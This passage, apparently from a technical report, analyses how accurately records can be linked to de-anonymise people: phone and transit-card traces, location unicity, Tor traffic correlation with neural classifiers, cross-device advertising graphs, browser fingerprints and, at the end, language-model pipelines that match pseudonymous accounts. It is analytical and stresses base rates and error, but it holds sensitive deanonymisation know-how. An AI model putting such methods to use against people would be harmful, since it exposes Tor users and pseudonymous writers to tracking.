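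Naini and colleagues also ran an open-set test with 5,000 customers from each week, 3,750 of whom appeared in both. Linking all 5,000 gave 1,672 correct links, a precision of 33%. When they gave the method the number of customers the two weeks had in common, it made only 3,750 links, and 36% of them were correct. The improvement was small because most of the errors involved customers whose true match was available. Linking all 5,000 had produced 3,328 wrong links, but only 1,250 customers in the first week had no match.

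Less precise locations made the task much harder. In another sample of 46,986 customers, the data gave the administrative district of each call instead of the antenna, and the method linked 4.4% correctly.

### Phones and transit cards

When records from two companies cover the same week, an analyst can compare the locations they list for the same moment. Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues (2018) did this in *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets*, using a week of data from Singapore in 2011. One dataset listed the calls and text messages of 2,844,721 phone users, with the location of the antenna that handled each one. The other listed the journeys of 3,348,628 transit cards, with the time and place of each tap on a bus or at a station.

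If a phone and a card belong to one person, they must be in the same area whenever their owner uses both at about the same time. Kondor and colleagues counted a coincidence when a phone record and a card tap were close in both time and place. They allowed 10 minutes and 500 metres for walking to or from a stop, and 5 minutes and 2 kilometres for travelling. They ruled out a phone for a card if a record from the phone and a tap of the card were close in time but too far apart in space. For each card, they chose the remaining phone with the most coincidences.

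Nobody knew which phone really belonged to which card, so the researchers could not count correct links. They instead estimated how often the right phone would win. Suppose the right phone has m coincidences with a card. Let q(m) be the probability that a stranger's phone has at least m coincidences with that card and no alibi. With n phones in the data, the probability that no stranger does as well is

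γ(m) = (1 − q(m))ⁿ

Kondor and colleagues call γ the *matchability parameter*. Because the exponent n is about 2.84 million, γ is high only if q is extremely small. If one stranger in a million would match as well as the right phone, γ is only 6%. For γ to reach 90%, q has to be about one in 27 million.

The number of coincidences for the right phone varies, because its owner might not make any calls near the time of a journey. The overall chance of success is therefore an average over the possible values of m:

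success = Σ P(m) γ(m)

P(m) is the probability that the right phone has exactly m coincidences. The researchers estimated it by counting how often phone records and taps fell close together in time. They ignored location because, if a phone and card have the same owner, records that are close in time should also be close in space.

A week usually gave too few coincidences. A person who made three trips and between five and ten calls or texts a day could expect between one and five, and with so few, some stranger among 2.84 million was likely to do as well. The success rate rose steeply with more coincidences. Kondor and colleagues fitted a curve to their estimates, which gives these values:

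| Expected coincidences | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 8 | 54% |
| 16 | 90% |

Observing people for twice as long should roughly double the expected number of coincidences, which moves a person one row down the table, so the estimated success rate rises quickly with time. Across all users, it was 8.1% after one week and 26% after four. For people who used public transport regularly, it was 16.8% and 55%. The estimates beyond the first week are extrapolations.

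More frequent records have a similar effect. For regular passengers whose phones produced about one record an hour, estimated success rose from 14% after one week to over 92% after four. If both datasets had about one record an hour, estimated success was 95.6% after one week. Phones with data connections can easily produce records that often, so the low figures for calls and texts in 2011 understate what an operator could do with its full records.

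However, all these success rates assume that the card's owner has a phone in the data. The operator had a little over 45% of the mobile market. If card owners were typical of the market, choosing the best-matching phone for every regular passenger would be correct for only about 7.5% of them after one week and 25% after four.

The calculation also assumes that different people move independently. A couple who commute together produce many coincidences between one partner's card and the other's phone, and more weeks of the same commute may not separate them. Kondor and colleagues also gave a coincidence at a crowded station the same weight as one at a remote bus stop. Giving more weight to less-visited places, as Fellegi and Sunter did with rare names, could improve the results.

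### How many people share four places and times

An observer who knows exactly where a target's phone was needs far fewer points. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, measured this with three months of records from a million phone users, which gave locations to within about a square kilometre and times to the hour. They took a few random points, each a place and an hour, from one person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained all of them. They call the share of people whose points do not all appear together in anyone else's record *unicity*.

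With three points, unicity fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. As with the Wi-Fi fingerprints at the music festival, this decline was slower than if everyone were equally easy to confuse, in which case unicity would have fallen to about 82%. With four points, unicity was still 98% among a million people.

Earlier critics had argued that results like these would not hold for whole countries. One of them, the privacy researcher Khaled El Emam, estimated that four points would identify only about 1% of people in a dataset of 20 million. His method assumed that everyone who was not unique matched exactly one other person. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the method on their own data, using two points. It predicted that unicity would fall from 86% among 200,000 people to 30% among a million, but the measured figure was about 70%.

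To estimate unicity in larger populations, they built a simple model of how people move between nearby antennas and when they use their phones. In a dataset of 60 million people, it predicted that four points would identify 93% of people. They also calculated a lower limit that did not depend on this model. They proved that the decline in unicity slows as the population grows, if people's movements are independent draws from the same distribution. Extending the decline measured near one million people in a straight line therefore gives a lower limit for larger populations. At 60 million people, that limit is 22% for four points and 87% for five.

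These percentages are much higher than Kondor's success rates, but the task was easier. Farzanehfar and colleagues took the known points from the target's own record, so the target was always in the data and every point matched exactly. In Singapore, the two companies recorded different events, and many taps had no phone record close in time. A person can be unique in both datasets and still have too few coincidences for an analyst to link the two records.

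Exact points would still make tracking reliable even if some targets were absent from the data. If a target is absent, the chance that someone else's record contains all four points is one minus unicity, or 7% for the model's 60 million people. If only one search in three were for a person in the data, at least 87% of the searches that find a single record would find the right person, because four exact points together have a very large likelihood ratio. Less certain observations would give a worse result, since a wrong time or an unexpected antenna could eliminate the right record.

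### Learning similarity from internet scanners

More recent work uses neural networks to learn which features of traffic are distinctive. The model that Presberger and colleagues presented in June 2026 learns from a *network telescope*, a large set of unused internet addresses whose incoming traffic is recorded. Ordinary users have no reason to contact these addresses. The traffic comes mainly from machines that scan the internet, along with misconfigured computers and side effects of attacks, so the model learns to recognise these sources rather than people.

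The telescope covers 10.5 million addresses, and the researchers used one hour of its traffic from July 2024. They divided the traffic from each source into sequences of 128 records. Each record gave the destination, the type of traffic and the time since the previous record, but not the source's address. They trained the model by *contrastive learning*, in which it learned to give pairs of sequences from the same source a higher similarity than pairs from different sources. This required no human labels, because the source addresses already showed which sequences belonged together.

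The model also worked on sources that were not in its training data. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity was 0.893 for two sequences from the same source and 0.019 for two from different sources. Pairs of different addresses belonging to the same scanning organisation averaged 0.529, and many scored no higher than pairs from different organisations.

A large difference between the average scores of matches and non-matches does not establish high precision, because precision depends on the highest-scoring non-matches. The test data contained about 200,000 sources that were new to the model. Suppose that one in a thousand pairs from different sources scored as high as a typical pair from the same source. A search for one source's match among all 200,000 would then return about 200 false candidates, but such high-scoring pairs would raise the average score for non-matches by less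 than 0.001.

Presberger and colleagues measured precision in their clustering test, but matches were far more common there than in a search among 200,000 sources. They describe their results as exploratory. All the sequences also came from the same hour, and in the test of recognising a single source, each matching pair came from one unchanged address. A resolver trying to follow its users would have to recognise them the next day, after their addresses and some of their activities had changed.

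## Matching traffic that enters and leaves the Tor network

Tor is an anonymity network with about 3 million daily users, according to *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A user's traffic passes through three of its roughly 10,000 relays, wrapped in layers of encryption. The first relay has the user's internet address and the last has the destination, but no single relay has both. The encryption hides the content of the traffic but not its timing or volume. Tor cannot hold traffic back for hours to disguise it because web pages have to load quickly, as *Traffic correlation using netflows* (Tor Project, 2014) explains.

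Someone who records traffic at both ends therefore faces a linkage problem. A *flow* is the traffic of one connection recorded on one side. If N connections pass through the network, each side has N flows, which makes N² pairs and N matches, so prevalence is 1 in N, as in the March and April logs. The two flows of a match are recordings of the same events moments apart, so they are much more alike than one person's phone calls from two different weeks. They still differ, because congestion inside Tor delays packets unpredictably and the relays repackage the data.

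### DeepCorr and DeepCoFFEA

In *DeepCorr*, Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2018) trained a neural network to score pairs of flows by their packet timings and sizes. They generated the traffic by visiting 50,000 popular websites over Tor, so they knew which flows belonged together, and they kept half of the connections for testing. Comparing every entering flow with every leaving one gave 25,000 matches and about 620 million non-matches. Using the first 300 packets of each flow, DeepCorr had a recall of nearly 80% at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, while earlier methods found less than 5% of matches at that rate. But each entering flow would still have had about 25 false links on average, so precision would have been only 3%.

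The paper's headline accuracy is 96%, compared with 4% for an earlier method, RAPTOR. For that comparison, Nasr and colleagues linked each flow only to its highest-scoring candidate, as RAPTOR's evaluation had done with just 50 connections. They found that recall and the false positive rate barely changed as they added flows to the test, and concluded that DeepCorr would perform similarly on much larger sets. The two rates may well stay the same, but precision would still fall as the set grows.

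Oh, Yang and colleagues, in *DeepCoFFEA* (2022), set out to solve this problem. Their system divides 25 seconds of each flow into 11 overlapping windows and decides for each window whether the two flows look alike. It links the flows if at least nine windows agree. In a test with 10,000 connections, it had a recall of 85% at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, while DeepCorr had a recall of 7.6%. The table applies DeepCoFFEA's rates to different numbers of simultaneous flows, all with a partner on the other side:

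| Flows on each side | True links | False links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 850 | 100 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 8,500 | 9,999 | 46% |
| 1 million | 850,000 | 100 million | 0.8% |

Only the middle row corresponds to a test the researchers ran. An observer of a million flows would also choose a stricter threshold. Reaching 90% precision at the same recall would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 11 million.

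### Combining the windows

Agreement in a single window is weak evidence that two flows match. In a smaller test with 2,094 connections, Oh and colleagues found that comparing a single window correctly identified 97.6% of matches on average, but also accepted 12.5% of non-matches. Agreement in one window therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 7.8. If the windows' errors were independent, each further agreement would multiply the odds of a match by 7.8. Seven agreements would give a ratio of about 1.8 million, enough to make a match more likely than not among a million flows. One more window would make up for a nearly eightfold increase in traffic, much as an extra independent field makes up for a larger set of records.

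The measured improvement was much smaller than it would have been with independent errors. If errors were independent, at least nine of 11 windows would agree for only 1 in 3.1 million non-matches. The actual false positive rate after the vote was 0.13%, or 1 in 770, which is about 4,000 times higher. The vote also missed 2% of matches, compared with the 0.2% expected with independent errors. A link from the vote has a likelihood ratio of about 750, only slightly higher than the ratio from three independent windows that agree. Among a million flows, precision would be 75% with independent errors, but it is below 0.1% at the measured rates.

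The errors are correlated partly because the windows overlap. Each lasts five seconds and starts two seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share three seconds of traffic. Two unrelated flows may also resemble each other throughout, for example if both are large, steady downloads. As with the housemates' records, multiplying the ratios then counts the same resemblance several times. Observing each flow for longer did not solve the problem either, because the system's performance began to decline beyond 25 seconds, when many pages had little left to load.

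### A realistic number of matches

In November 2026, Hong and colleagues published an evaluation that dropped the assumption that every flow has a partner. Their system, InstantCoFFEA, uses DeepCoFFEA's neural networks but gives a candidate more weight the higher it ranks in each window. To find out how many matches an observer would have, they simulated ten-minute periods on the Tor network of May 2026. An observer running relays with about 1% of the network's bandwidth recorded 13,889 entering flows and 36,300 leaving ones. Only 352 of the possible pairs were matches, a prevalence of 1 in 1.43 million.

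This is far below 1 in 36,300 because the observer could not see the other end of most recorded flows. Suppose the network carries T connections, and the observer independently sees a share *a* of them entering and a share *b* leaving. This gives *a*T × *b*T pairs, of which *ab*T are matches, so prevalence is 1/T. The simulated network carried about 1.4 million connections, which agrees with the result. Seeing more of the network hardly changes prevalence, because matches and non-matches grow in nearly the same proportion. In one version of the simulation, an observer at the Amsterdam Internet Exchange, a hub where networks pass traffic to each other, saw both ends of 13% of connections, but prevalence was still about 1 in a million.

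Hong and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. When every flow had a partner, InstantCoFFEA scored 0.96 and DeepCoFFEA 0.94. In the simulated setting, with 352 matches, the scores fell to 0.53 and 0.42. The researchers concluded that the low prevalence of matches had replaced the amount of computation required as the main obstacle to matching flows on a large scale.

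An average over all thresholds doesn't show how well the system works at a strict one. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100 million, InstantCoFFEA found 98 of the 352 matches. Across 504 million pairs, that rate gives about five false links, so precision is about 95%. With so few errors, the true precision could easily be 90%. The observer misses 72% of the matches but can be fairly confident in the links found.

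Those 98 connections are about 1 in 14,000 of the network's total, so an observer of this size learns nothing about most users. If the same recall and false positive rate held at the Amsterdam exchange, an observer there would make about 50,000 true links and 1,900 false ones in ten minutes. At that scale, Hong and colleagues measured only computing time and memory, so nobody knows whether the rates would hold.

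The test flows may also have been easier to tell apart than real ones. They came from the DeepCoFFEA recordings, in which every connection went to a different website. Real users often open the same popular pages, and their flows may look alike. Some of the resulting errors would not matter to the observer, who would still identify the right site after linking a user to someone else's visit to it.

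*RECTor* (2025) tested a system on flows that were more alike. The flows without a partner came from the same websites and routes through Tor as the flows with one. But the test had only 500 flows on each side, or 250,000 pairs, far too few to measure a false positive rate of 1 in a million. The code repository for another system, jpark60's *ESPRESSO*, gives a recall above 90% at about that rate. If every flow had a partner, precision would be 99% among 10,000 flows and 47% among a million. At the prevalence in Hong's simulation, it would be 39%.

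### The dispute over base rates

Tor's developers and critics argued about prevalence long before these systems existed. The common view was that anyone watching both ends of a connection could link them. Paul Syverson, one of Tor's original designers, wrote in *Practical Vulnerabilities of the Tor Anonymity Network* that passive watching was enough "to guarantee identification with no false positives".

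The23rd Raccoon (2008), a pseudonymous critic, challenged this view on a Tor mailing list. *How I Learned to Stop Ph34ring NSA and Love the Base Rate Fallacy* applied base rates to a network with 250,000 users and 5,000 simultaneous connections. Anderson (2008), replying under the same title, suspected that 5,000 was too low because an active user opens several connections at once. A higher number would strengthen the critic's case. Even among 5,000 connections, a method that is right on 99.9% of matches and 99.9% of non-matches makes five false links for every true one.

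In 2014, the Tor Project described a disagreement over whether matching would work at scale. Those who thought it would fail tended to assume a fixed accuracy, such as 99.9%, while their opponents said they could make it as accurate as they liked. The Tor Project hoped the truth was somewhere in between, and results since then suggest that it is. False positive rates can fall far below 1 in 1,000, but at the strictest setting in the 2026 evaluation, the better system missed most of the matches.

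One reply to the critics was that a classifier can accept only the best match for each flow, instead of every pair above a threshold. The mailing-list discussion *Tor and HTTPS graphic* (2012) attributes this point to the computer scientist George Danezis, who argued that it prevents precision from falling with the square of the number of flows. This helps when every flow has a partner, but in Hong's simulation at most 352 of the 13,889 entering flows had one. Linking every entering flow to its best candidate would therefore be right at most 2.5% of the time, however good the ranking.

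A stronger reply is that an investigator may already have a suspect. The Tor Project distinguishes between *traffic analysis*, which investigators use to find out whom to investigate, and *traffic confirmation*, which they use to test an existing suspicion. Tor is meant to make traffic analysis harder but cannot prevent traffic confirmation. This distinction is similar to the one between user discovery and tracking, except that in traffic confirmation the investigator also has a particular destination in mind.

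The Tor Project's post responded to a study that matched flows using only the traffic summaries that routers keep. The study found the right source in about 81% of its experiments, with a false positive rate of 6%. The post said that at that rate, a search through 100,000 flows would return 6,000 false candidates, though it cautioned that the study might define the rate differently. A message on another mailing list, *81% of Tor users can be de-anonymised by analysing router information* (2014), made the same objection. It added that the method might work better with a prior hypothesis, for example that a specific employee of the US National Security Agency was in contact with a whistleblowing platform.

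These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 14. If other evidence makes it 50% likely that the suspect is the right person, a match raises that to 93%. If the suspect is one of 100,000 equally likely people, a match raises the probability only to about 0.01%. The other evidence must be independent of the traffic, so an investigator who picked the suspect because the flows matched cannot use the same match as confirmation.

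A short list of suspects has a similar effect. Suppose investigators have 20 suspects and a 1% chance that one of them is behind a particular connection. With DeepCoFFEA's true positive rate of 85% and false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, they can expect 0.0085 true links and 0.002 false ones per connection, so about 81% of links would be correct.

Observers can also wait for the same user to visit the same site again. At the rates just used, one link has a likelihood ratio of 8,500. Two independent links have a ratio of about 72 million, enough to raise a prior probability of one in a million to 99%. The evidence is this strong only if few others visit the site. Suppose a million flows leave Tor at any moment, and 10,000 of them go to one popular site. The system would falsely link a user who never visits that site to at least one of these flows 63% of the time. It would link a user who is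 really there to at least one of them 94% of the time, so each repetition multiplies the odds by only 1.5. For a site that receives ten of the flows, each repetition multiplies the odds by about 850.

Experiments on how well censors can recognise Tor connections disguised as ordinary traffic, a related task, show how much repetition can help. Lantern, a maker of anti-censorship software, summarises a 2024 study in which one classifier's precision fell from 97% on equal numbers of disguised and ordinary flows to 3% when ordinary flows were 1,000 times as common. When the researchers combined a neural network's decisions over several flows from the same host, all the false positives disappeared after at most 38 flows per host. But a censor can see which flows share a host, whereas someone matching Tor traffic has to recognise both the user and the destination each time.

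Raccoon23's *TOP SECRET BULLETIN ABOUT THE RACCOON EFFECT* (2020), a satirical sequel to the 2008 post, relied on this difficulty in its answer to long-term observation. Many websites share the same cloud servers, and encryption increasingly hides which one a user is visiting. The post also argued that splitting each user's traffic over several routes and adding dummy traffic would make observers wait longer for enough evidence. Tor has since introduced a form of splitting called Conflux. Hong and colleagues could not evaluate it because no existing set of matched flows contains Conflux traffic.

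## Joining browsers and devices for advertising

Someone who looks at running shoes on a phone and later buys a pair on a laptop can appear to an advertiser as two people. The phone has an advertising identifier, and the laptop's browser has a *cookie*, a small file that a website or advertising company stores there to recognise the browser when it returns. Nothing in one refers to the other. A company that links them can show the person related ads on both devices, limit how often each ad appears, and find out which ad led to the sale.

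A *device graph* is a record of such links. *Machine learning approach to cross-device identification of users* (Jukiewicz, Bogacki and Dembczyński, 2018) represents it as a network with a point for each device and connections between all devices that belong to the same user. A *deterministic* link is based on an identifier that appears on both devices, such as a login or an email address. A *probabilistic* link is based on weaker evidence, such as shared internet addresses or similar habits or software, and a company records one when a pair's score passes a threshold.

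Deterministic links can be wrong too, for example when a couple share a shopping account. The advertising company Criteo builds its graph from scrambled customer numbers and email addresses, and has to filter out bad data that could join all the devices together. Jukiewicz and colleagues say the quality of login-based graphs is far from perfect, yet companies use these graphs to train and test probabilistic ones. If a model correctly separates the couple's phones, a test against their shared login counts that as a mistake.

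### Two public contests

In 2015 Drawbridge, a company that sold probabilistic links, supplied data for a contest at ICDM, an academic conference on data mining. According to ICDM's *Call for Contests*, the contest was meant to prove that companies could connect devices without names, email addresses or phone numbers. Contestants received records of mobile devices and browser cookies, including the internet addresses where each had appeared, and had to list the cookies that belonged to each device's owner.

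The organisers had planned to use the area under the precision-recall curve, but the final measure was F0.5. It belongs to a family of scores that combine precision p and recall r:

F_β = (1 + β²)pr / (β²p + r)

With β = 1, this is the familiar F1, which treats the two equally. With β = 0.5, precision counts for more. If one system has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, and another has the reverse, both have an F1 of 0.64, but their F0.5 scores are 0.78 and 0.55. Rewriting the formula in counts shows why. With T true links, F false links and M missed matches,

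F0.5 = 1.25T / (1.25T + F + 0.25M)

so one false link costs as much as four missed matches. The contest calculated this score for each device and then took the average.

*Cross-Device Tracking* (Díaz-Morales, 2015) describes the system that came third among 340 teams, with a score of 0.88. *Cross-Device Consumer Identification* (Kejela and Rong, 2015) describes the ninth-place system, which scored 0.855, so the leading teams' scores were close.

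Díaz-Morales's system ruled out most possible pairs before applying its classifier. It first selected cookies that had appeared at the same internet addresses as the device, ignoring addresses that many devices or cookies used. If that produced no candidates, it relaxed the limits. This left 1,505,453 candidate pairs for the 61,156 test devices, about 25 per device, and the right cookies were among the candidates for 98.3% of devices.

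Accepting every candidate gave a score of 0.5. A device with one matching cookie among 25 candidates would score only 0.05 under that rule, so the candidate lists must have been very uneven, with few or no wrong candidates for many devices and a great many for others. A classifier raised the score to 0.875, and several refinements added the last 0.005.

The classifier's scores were also a good guide to which matches to trust. For 62% of devices, the second-best candidate scored below 0.1, and the average F0.5 for those devices was above 0.99. A company that linked only these devices would make very few mistakes.

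Two features of the contest made it easier than linking devices from scratch. Nearly every device had a matching cookie, so contestants rarely had to recognise that a device had none. Drawbridge also supplied codes showing which of the known cookies belonged to the same person, so contestants who found one of them could find the rest. The contest therefore only partly tested linking without deterministic information.

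Scores were much lower in the 2016 CIKM Cup, a contest at another academic conference. Contestants had to find pairs of devices or browsers that belonged to the same person, from among 339,405 labelled "users" in the data. The data covered 66.8 million page visits, each with a time and a scrambled web address. Phan, Tay and Pham (2016) won with the method in *Cross Device Matching for Online Advertising with Neural Feature Ensembles*, which had a precision of 40% and a recall of 44%, for an F1 of 0.42.

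Phan and colleagues treated each browsing history as a document and each visited address as a word. Software for comparing texts then found the 18 most similar histories for each user. A classifier scored these candidates using the similarity of their browsing and the hours when they were active. The classifier worked better when trained on non-matches from among these candidates than on random ones, which are too easy to reject.

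The last step was to chain links into groups, limited to five devices because most people in the training data had three to five. This raised F1 from 0.4155 to 0.4204. *Cross-Device User Matching Based on Massive Browse Logs* (Lian and Xie, 2016) came second with 0.4167, so the winning entry would have finished behind it without this step.

The difference between 0.88 and 0.42 probably comes mainly from how far each dataset allowed the candidates to be narrowed. A shared home internet address is strong evidence, and in the ICDM data it cut the possibilities to a few dozen. The CIKM data had no internet addresses, and similar browsing is a much weaker filter. Tran (2016), in *Classification and Learning-to-rank Approaches for Cross-Device Matching at CIKM Cup 2016*, compared only pairs with some browsing in common, which still left about 56 million, and reached a final F1 of 0.36. Averaging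 over devices instead of pooling all the links may also have raised the ICDM scores somewhat. The choice of β does not explain the difference, since the CIKM winner's precision and recall give an F0.5 of 0.41.

The winning precision of 40% is more impressive than it looks because matches were so rare. The about 98,700 users outside the training set form 4.9 billion pairs, of which 215,307, or 1 in 22,600, were matches. Reaching 40% precision at that rate requires a likelihood ratio on the order of 10,000, compared with 99 for the 99% model in the March and April logs.

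### What 97.3% accuracy could mean

In the same years, Drawbridge advertised that its device graph was 97.3% accurate, a figure attributed to the audience-measurement company Nielsen. The figure alone does not show what Nielsen counted. *Predicting the Connection Between Mobile Devices and Cookies* (Nap, 2016), a student paper on the contest data, gives 97.3% as the precision of the contest's model.

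If 97.3% was the precision, about one link in 37 was false. A buyer would still need to know the recall, because a company can reach high precision by linking only the easiest pairs.

If it was pairwise accuracy, much less follows. Accuracy depends on prevalence p, recall r and the false positive rate f:

accuracy = pr + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The published figure of 97.3% is not enough to work out how often the graph was right on matches, how often it was right on non-matches, and what share of the test pairs were matches. Suppose the test used equal numbers of matches and non-matches, and the graph was right on 97.3% of each. With 25 candidates per device, as in the ICDM contest, and one match among them, the graph's precision would be 60%. With 22,600 pairs per match, as in the CIKM test set, it would be 0.16%.

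If the tested pairs instead had the ICDM mix, a rule that linked nothing would be 96% accurate. A graph with 97.3% accuracy would be wrong on 2.7% of pairs. It could have that error rate if it linked a third of the matches with no false links, or if it linked all of the matches with a precision of 60%.

The claim therefore gives neither the prevalence in the test nor the precision of the links. To calculate prevalence, a buyer would need the numbers of matches and non-matches. To calculate precision, they would also need either the recall or the false positive rate. They would also need to know how Nielsen chose the pairs and established which devices belonged together, because people who log in on all their devices may be easier to link than others.

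Nap's paper reports enough figures to estimate precision. Its decision tree was 91.6% accurate on 5,000 matches and 5,000 non-matches, with a recall of 85.3% and a false positive rate of 2.06%. At those rates, precision would be about 63% with 25 candidates per device. It may be lower in practice, because all the wrong candidates in such a list share an internet address with the device, while few random non-matches do.

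Precision also depends on the share of test pairs that are true matches. Volkova (2017), in *Using machine learning for cross-device tracking*, tested classifiers on traffic from three newspaper websites, using logins to establish the matches. On pairs from the Spanish newspaper El País, the best classifiers had a precision of 91%. But matches outnumbered non-matches in those pairs by 4.2 to 1, so linking every pair would have given a precision of 81%.

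### Browsing histories of 154,000 people

*GraphTrack* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested a method that can link devices even if they have no address or website in common. Suppose a person reads Twitter on a phone and Facebook on a desktop. The two browsing histories don't overlap, but they are still similar in an indirect way because many other people visit both sites.

GraphTrack builds one network that connects devices to the internet addresses they have used, and another that connects devices to websites. A random walk starts at one device and follows the connections, and is more likely to follow those the device used often. At each step, it has a 15% chance of jumping back to the start. Devices where the walk spends more time count as more similar to the starting device. GraphTrack links two devices if each is among the other's most similar, and treats a set of devices as one user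 if all of them are linked to each other.

The first test used about three weeks of browsing by 107 people, each with a phone and a desktop. GraphTrack was about 76% accurate without any labelled examples. *A Privacy Analysis of Cross-device Tracking*, the earlier study that collected this data, reported an F1 of 0.91. When Wang and colleagues ran that study's method with a fifth of the pairs as labelled examples, it was only 58% accurate. They could not repeat the earlier study's filtering of popular websites, which may explain part of the difference.

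The second test was far larger, with 335,434 devices belonging to 154,508 users of a single website. Only IP addresses were available. GraphTrack's accuracy was 43% without labelled examples and 60% when half the users were used as labelled examples.

These figures are lower than 97.3%, but they measure something much harder. Wang and colleagues scored predicted groups of devices, and a group was correct only if its devices belonged together. They also counted devices that the method wrongly left unmatched. Everyone in the data had at least two devices, so a method gained little by predicting that a device had no match. Pairwise accuracy would have been useless here because only about one pair in 279,000 was a match.

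Accuracy stayed about the same as the researchers increased the number of users from 9,000 to 90,000. They attribute this to shared addresses, which divide devices into geographic clusters with few users in each. New users mostly join other clusters, so they add few candidates for any given device. The objection from base rates can therefore fail when the population grows but the effective candidate pool does not.

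This result may not hold for a company that sees most of a country's traffic. The researchers grouped internet addresses into blocks of 256, and the data had more blocks than users. Only 22% of the blocks contained devices of more than one user. A large advertising network would see many households in the same block and would need full addresses or other evidence to tell them apart.

### Fingerprints that change and fingerprints that people share

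When people delete their cookies, a website can still try to recognise the browser by its fingerprint, the combination of its version, settings, fonts and other features. A fingerprint with more features is more likely to be unique, but also more likely to change, for example after an update.

FP-Stalker, which Antoine Vastel and colleagues presented in 2018, links a changed fingerprint to the browser most likely to have produced it. In a test with 1,905 browsers, it could track a browser for 54 days on average. In 2020, Song Li and Yinzhi Cao tried it on data from a website with more than a million browsers, where it was slow and had a poor F1 score. A method that tolerates changes has to accept fingerprints that are similar but not identical, and a larger population contains more similar fingerprints from different browsers.

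*Partial Device Fingerprints* (Ciere, Gañán and van Eeten, 2017) addresses the opposite case, in which fingerprints stay the same but many devices share them. Its model, developed at Delft University of Technology, estimates the probability that each pair of visits with the same fingerprint came from the same device, rather than simply declaring a link.

The calculation follows the same logic as Fellegi and Sunter's treatment of surnames, in which agreement on a rare name counts for more. Suppose a new visit has fingerprint f, and N devices have appeared so far, n_f of them with that fingerprint. The evidence from the fingerprint then favours a device already seen over a new one by a factor of

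(N + A) / n_f

where A is a constant that allows for new fingerprints. If A is small and N is 5,000, a fingerprint seen on one device gives a factor of about 5,000. One seen on 1,878 devices gives a factor of 2.7.

The model combines this with assumptions about how many devices there are and how often people visit. There are far too many ways of dividing the visits among devices to consider them all, so the model starts with a random division and repeatedly proposes small changes, such as moving a visit from one device to another. It accepts more plausible divisions more often. After hundreds of millions of steps, it estimates the probability that two visits belong to the same device as the share of divisions that put them together.

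Ciere and colleagues tested this on searches at Avito, a Russian classified ads site. They built deliberately weak fingerprints from the device model and browser family. The 4.3 million users shared only 9,252 fingerprints, and the ten most common covered 92% of users. The test used 124,331 searches by 5,000 of these users, and cookies identified who had made each search.

They scored the probabilities with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth, where a match counts as 1, a non-match counts as 0, and a lower score is better. The assumption that the same fingerprint always means the same device scored 0.925. Its error is 1 for every non-match and 0 for every match, so 92.5% of the pairs must have been non-matches. Linking on fingerprints alone would have had a precision of 7.5%, even among 5,000 people.

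The model scored 0.039 using the fingerprints and the typical number of searches per person, compared with 0.069 for giving every pair a probability of 7.5%. Adding the places people searched in lowered the score to 0.022, because people tend to search the same places repeatedly. The estimates were well calibrated, so users can choose a threshold to suit their purpose.

The probabilities apply only to the 5,000 users in the test. In the full dataset, the ten most common fingerprints covered an average of about 400,000 users each, so true matches would make up a far smaller share of the pairs with the same fingerprint. The model can allow for this because it estimates the number of devices, but the researchers did not test it on the full dataset. The model also assumes that fingerprints never change, so it does not address the problem FP-Stalker tried to solve.

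### The cost of a false link

The precision required depends on how the links will be used. Suppose showing an ad costs half a cent and reaching the right person is worth two cents. Showing the ad is then profitable on average if the link has more than a 25% chance of being correct, so links with the CIKM winner's 40% precision would be profitable on average. Detectives who used the same links to decide whose home to search would go to the wrong person six times out of ten. If they considered a wrongful search 99 times as bad as a missed suspect, they would need each link to have a 99% probability of being correct.

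False links can do more harm in some other commercial uses. If two flatmates' devices are wrongly linked, one of them could see ads based on the other's medical searches. Wang and colleagues suggest that a bank could use linked devices in its login checks, where a false link might lead it to trust a stranger's phone.

The same classifier can serve different purposes at different thresholds. On traffic from the Wall Street Journal's website, one of Volkova's classifiers had a precision of 76% and a recall of 80% at its default setting. Combining three classifiers and accepting only links with very high scores raised precision to 94%, but recall fell to 15% and pairwise accuracy fell from 91% to 83%. A model trained on one newspaper's site also worked badly on another's. Precision dropped to about 60% on the Winnipeg Free Press, so a company cannot assume that a threshold chosen on one site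 will suit the next.

Advertisers often see a *match rate*, which the trade-press guide *Explaining identity resolution* (Rijo, 2026) defines as how many of an advertiser's customer records a platform recognises. It does not measure precision, and a lower threshold can raise it by adding false links. Companies also limit how far links can spread. Adobe's system, for example, allows at most 50 identifiers in one profile and lets customers limit a profile to one identifier of a certain type.

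Since September 2024, the technical standard for automated ad auctions has included fields for the company that linked an identifier and a code for the method it used. Code 3 means that the user logged in, and code 5 means that the company inferred the link from signals such as the internet address and browser. None of these fields gives the probability that the link is correct. A buyer for whom false links are expensive can accept only code 3, but will then miss people who do not log in, and may still mistake one partner for the other when a couple shares an account.

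## Matching pseudonymous accounts with large language models

People who write under a pseudonym show other users little except their text. One comment may mention a city, another a former employer, and a third a strong dislike of a certain film. Few people fit all three, but earlier linkage methods could use such details only if they were already in a table. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public ratings on IMDb, where both sources consisted of titles, scores and dates. A large language model can extract comparable details from ordinary writing.

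In February 2026, a team led from ETH Zurich published tests of how well this works. Lermen explains in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* that truly pseudonymous accounts make poor test material because researchers do not want to unmask the owners and could not check whether a proposed name was right. The team therefore used pairs of accounts that it knew belonged to the same person. In one test, the owners had connected the accounts themselves, and the researchers removed the connection. In the others, the researchers divided one person's posts between two artificial accounts.

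### How the system finds a match

A language model first condenses each account into a short profile. The system turns each profile into a list of numbers, so that profiles with similar meanings get similar lists, and keeps the candidates closest to the account it is trying to match. This works like blocking and cuts tens of thousands of candidates to between 15 and 100. A language model then compares the remaining profiles and picks the most likely match. The system scores how plausible that match is and returns no link if the score is below a threshold.

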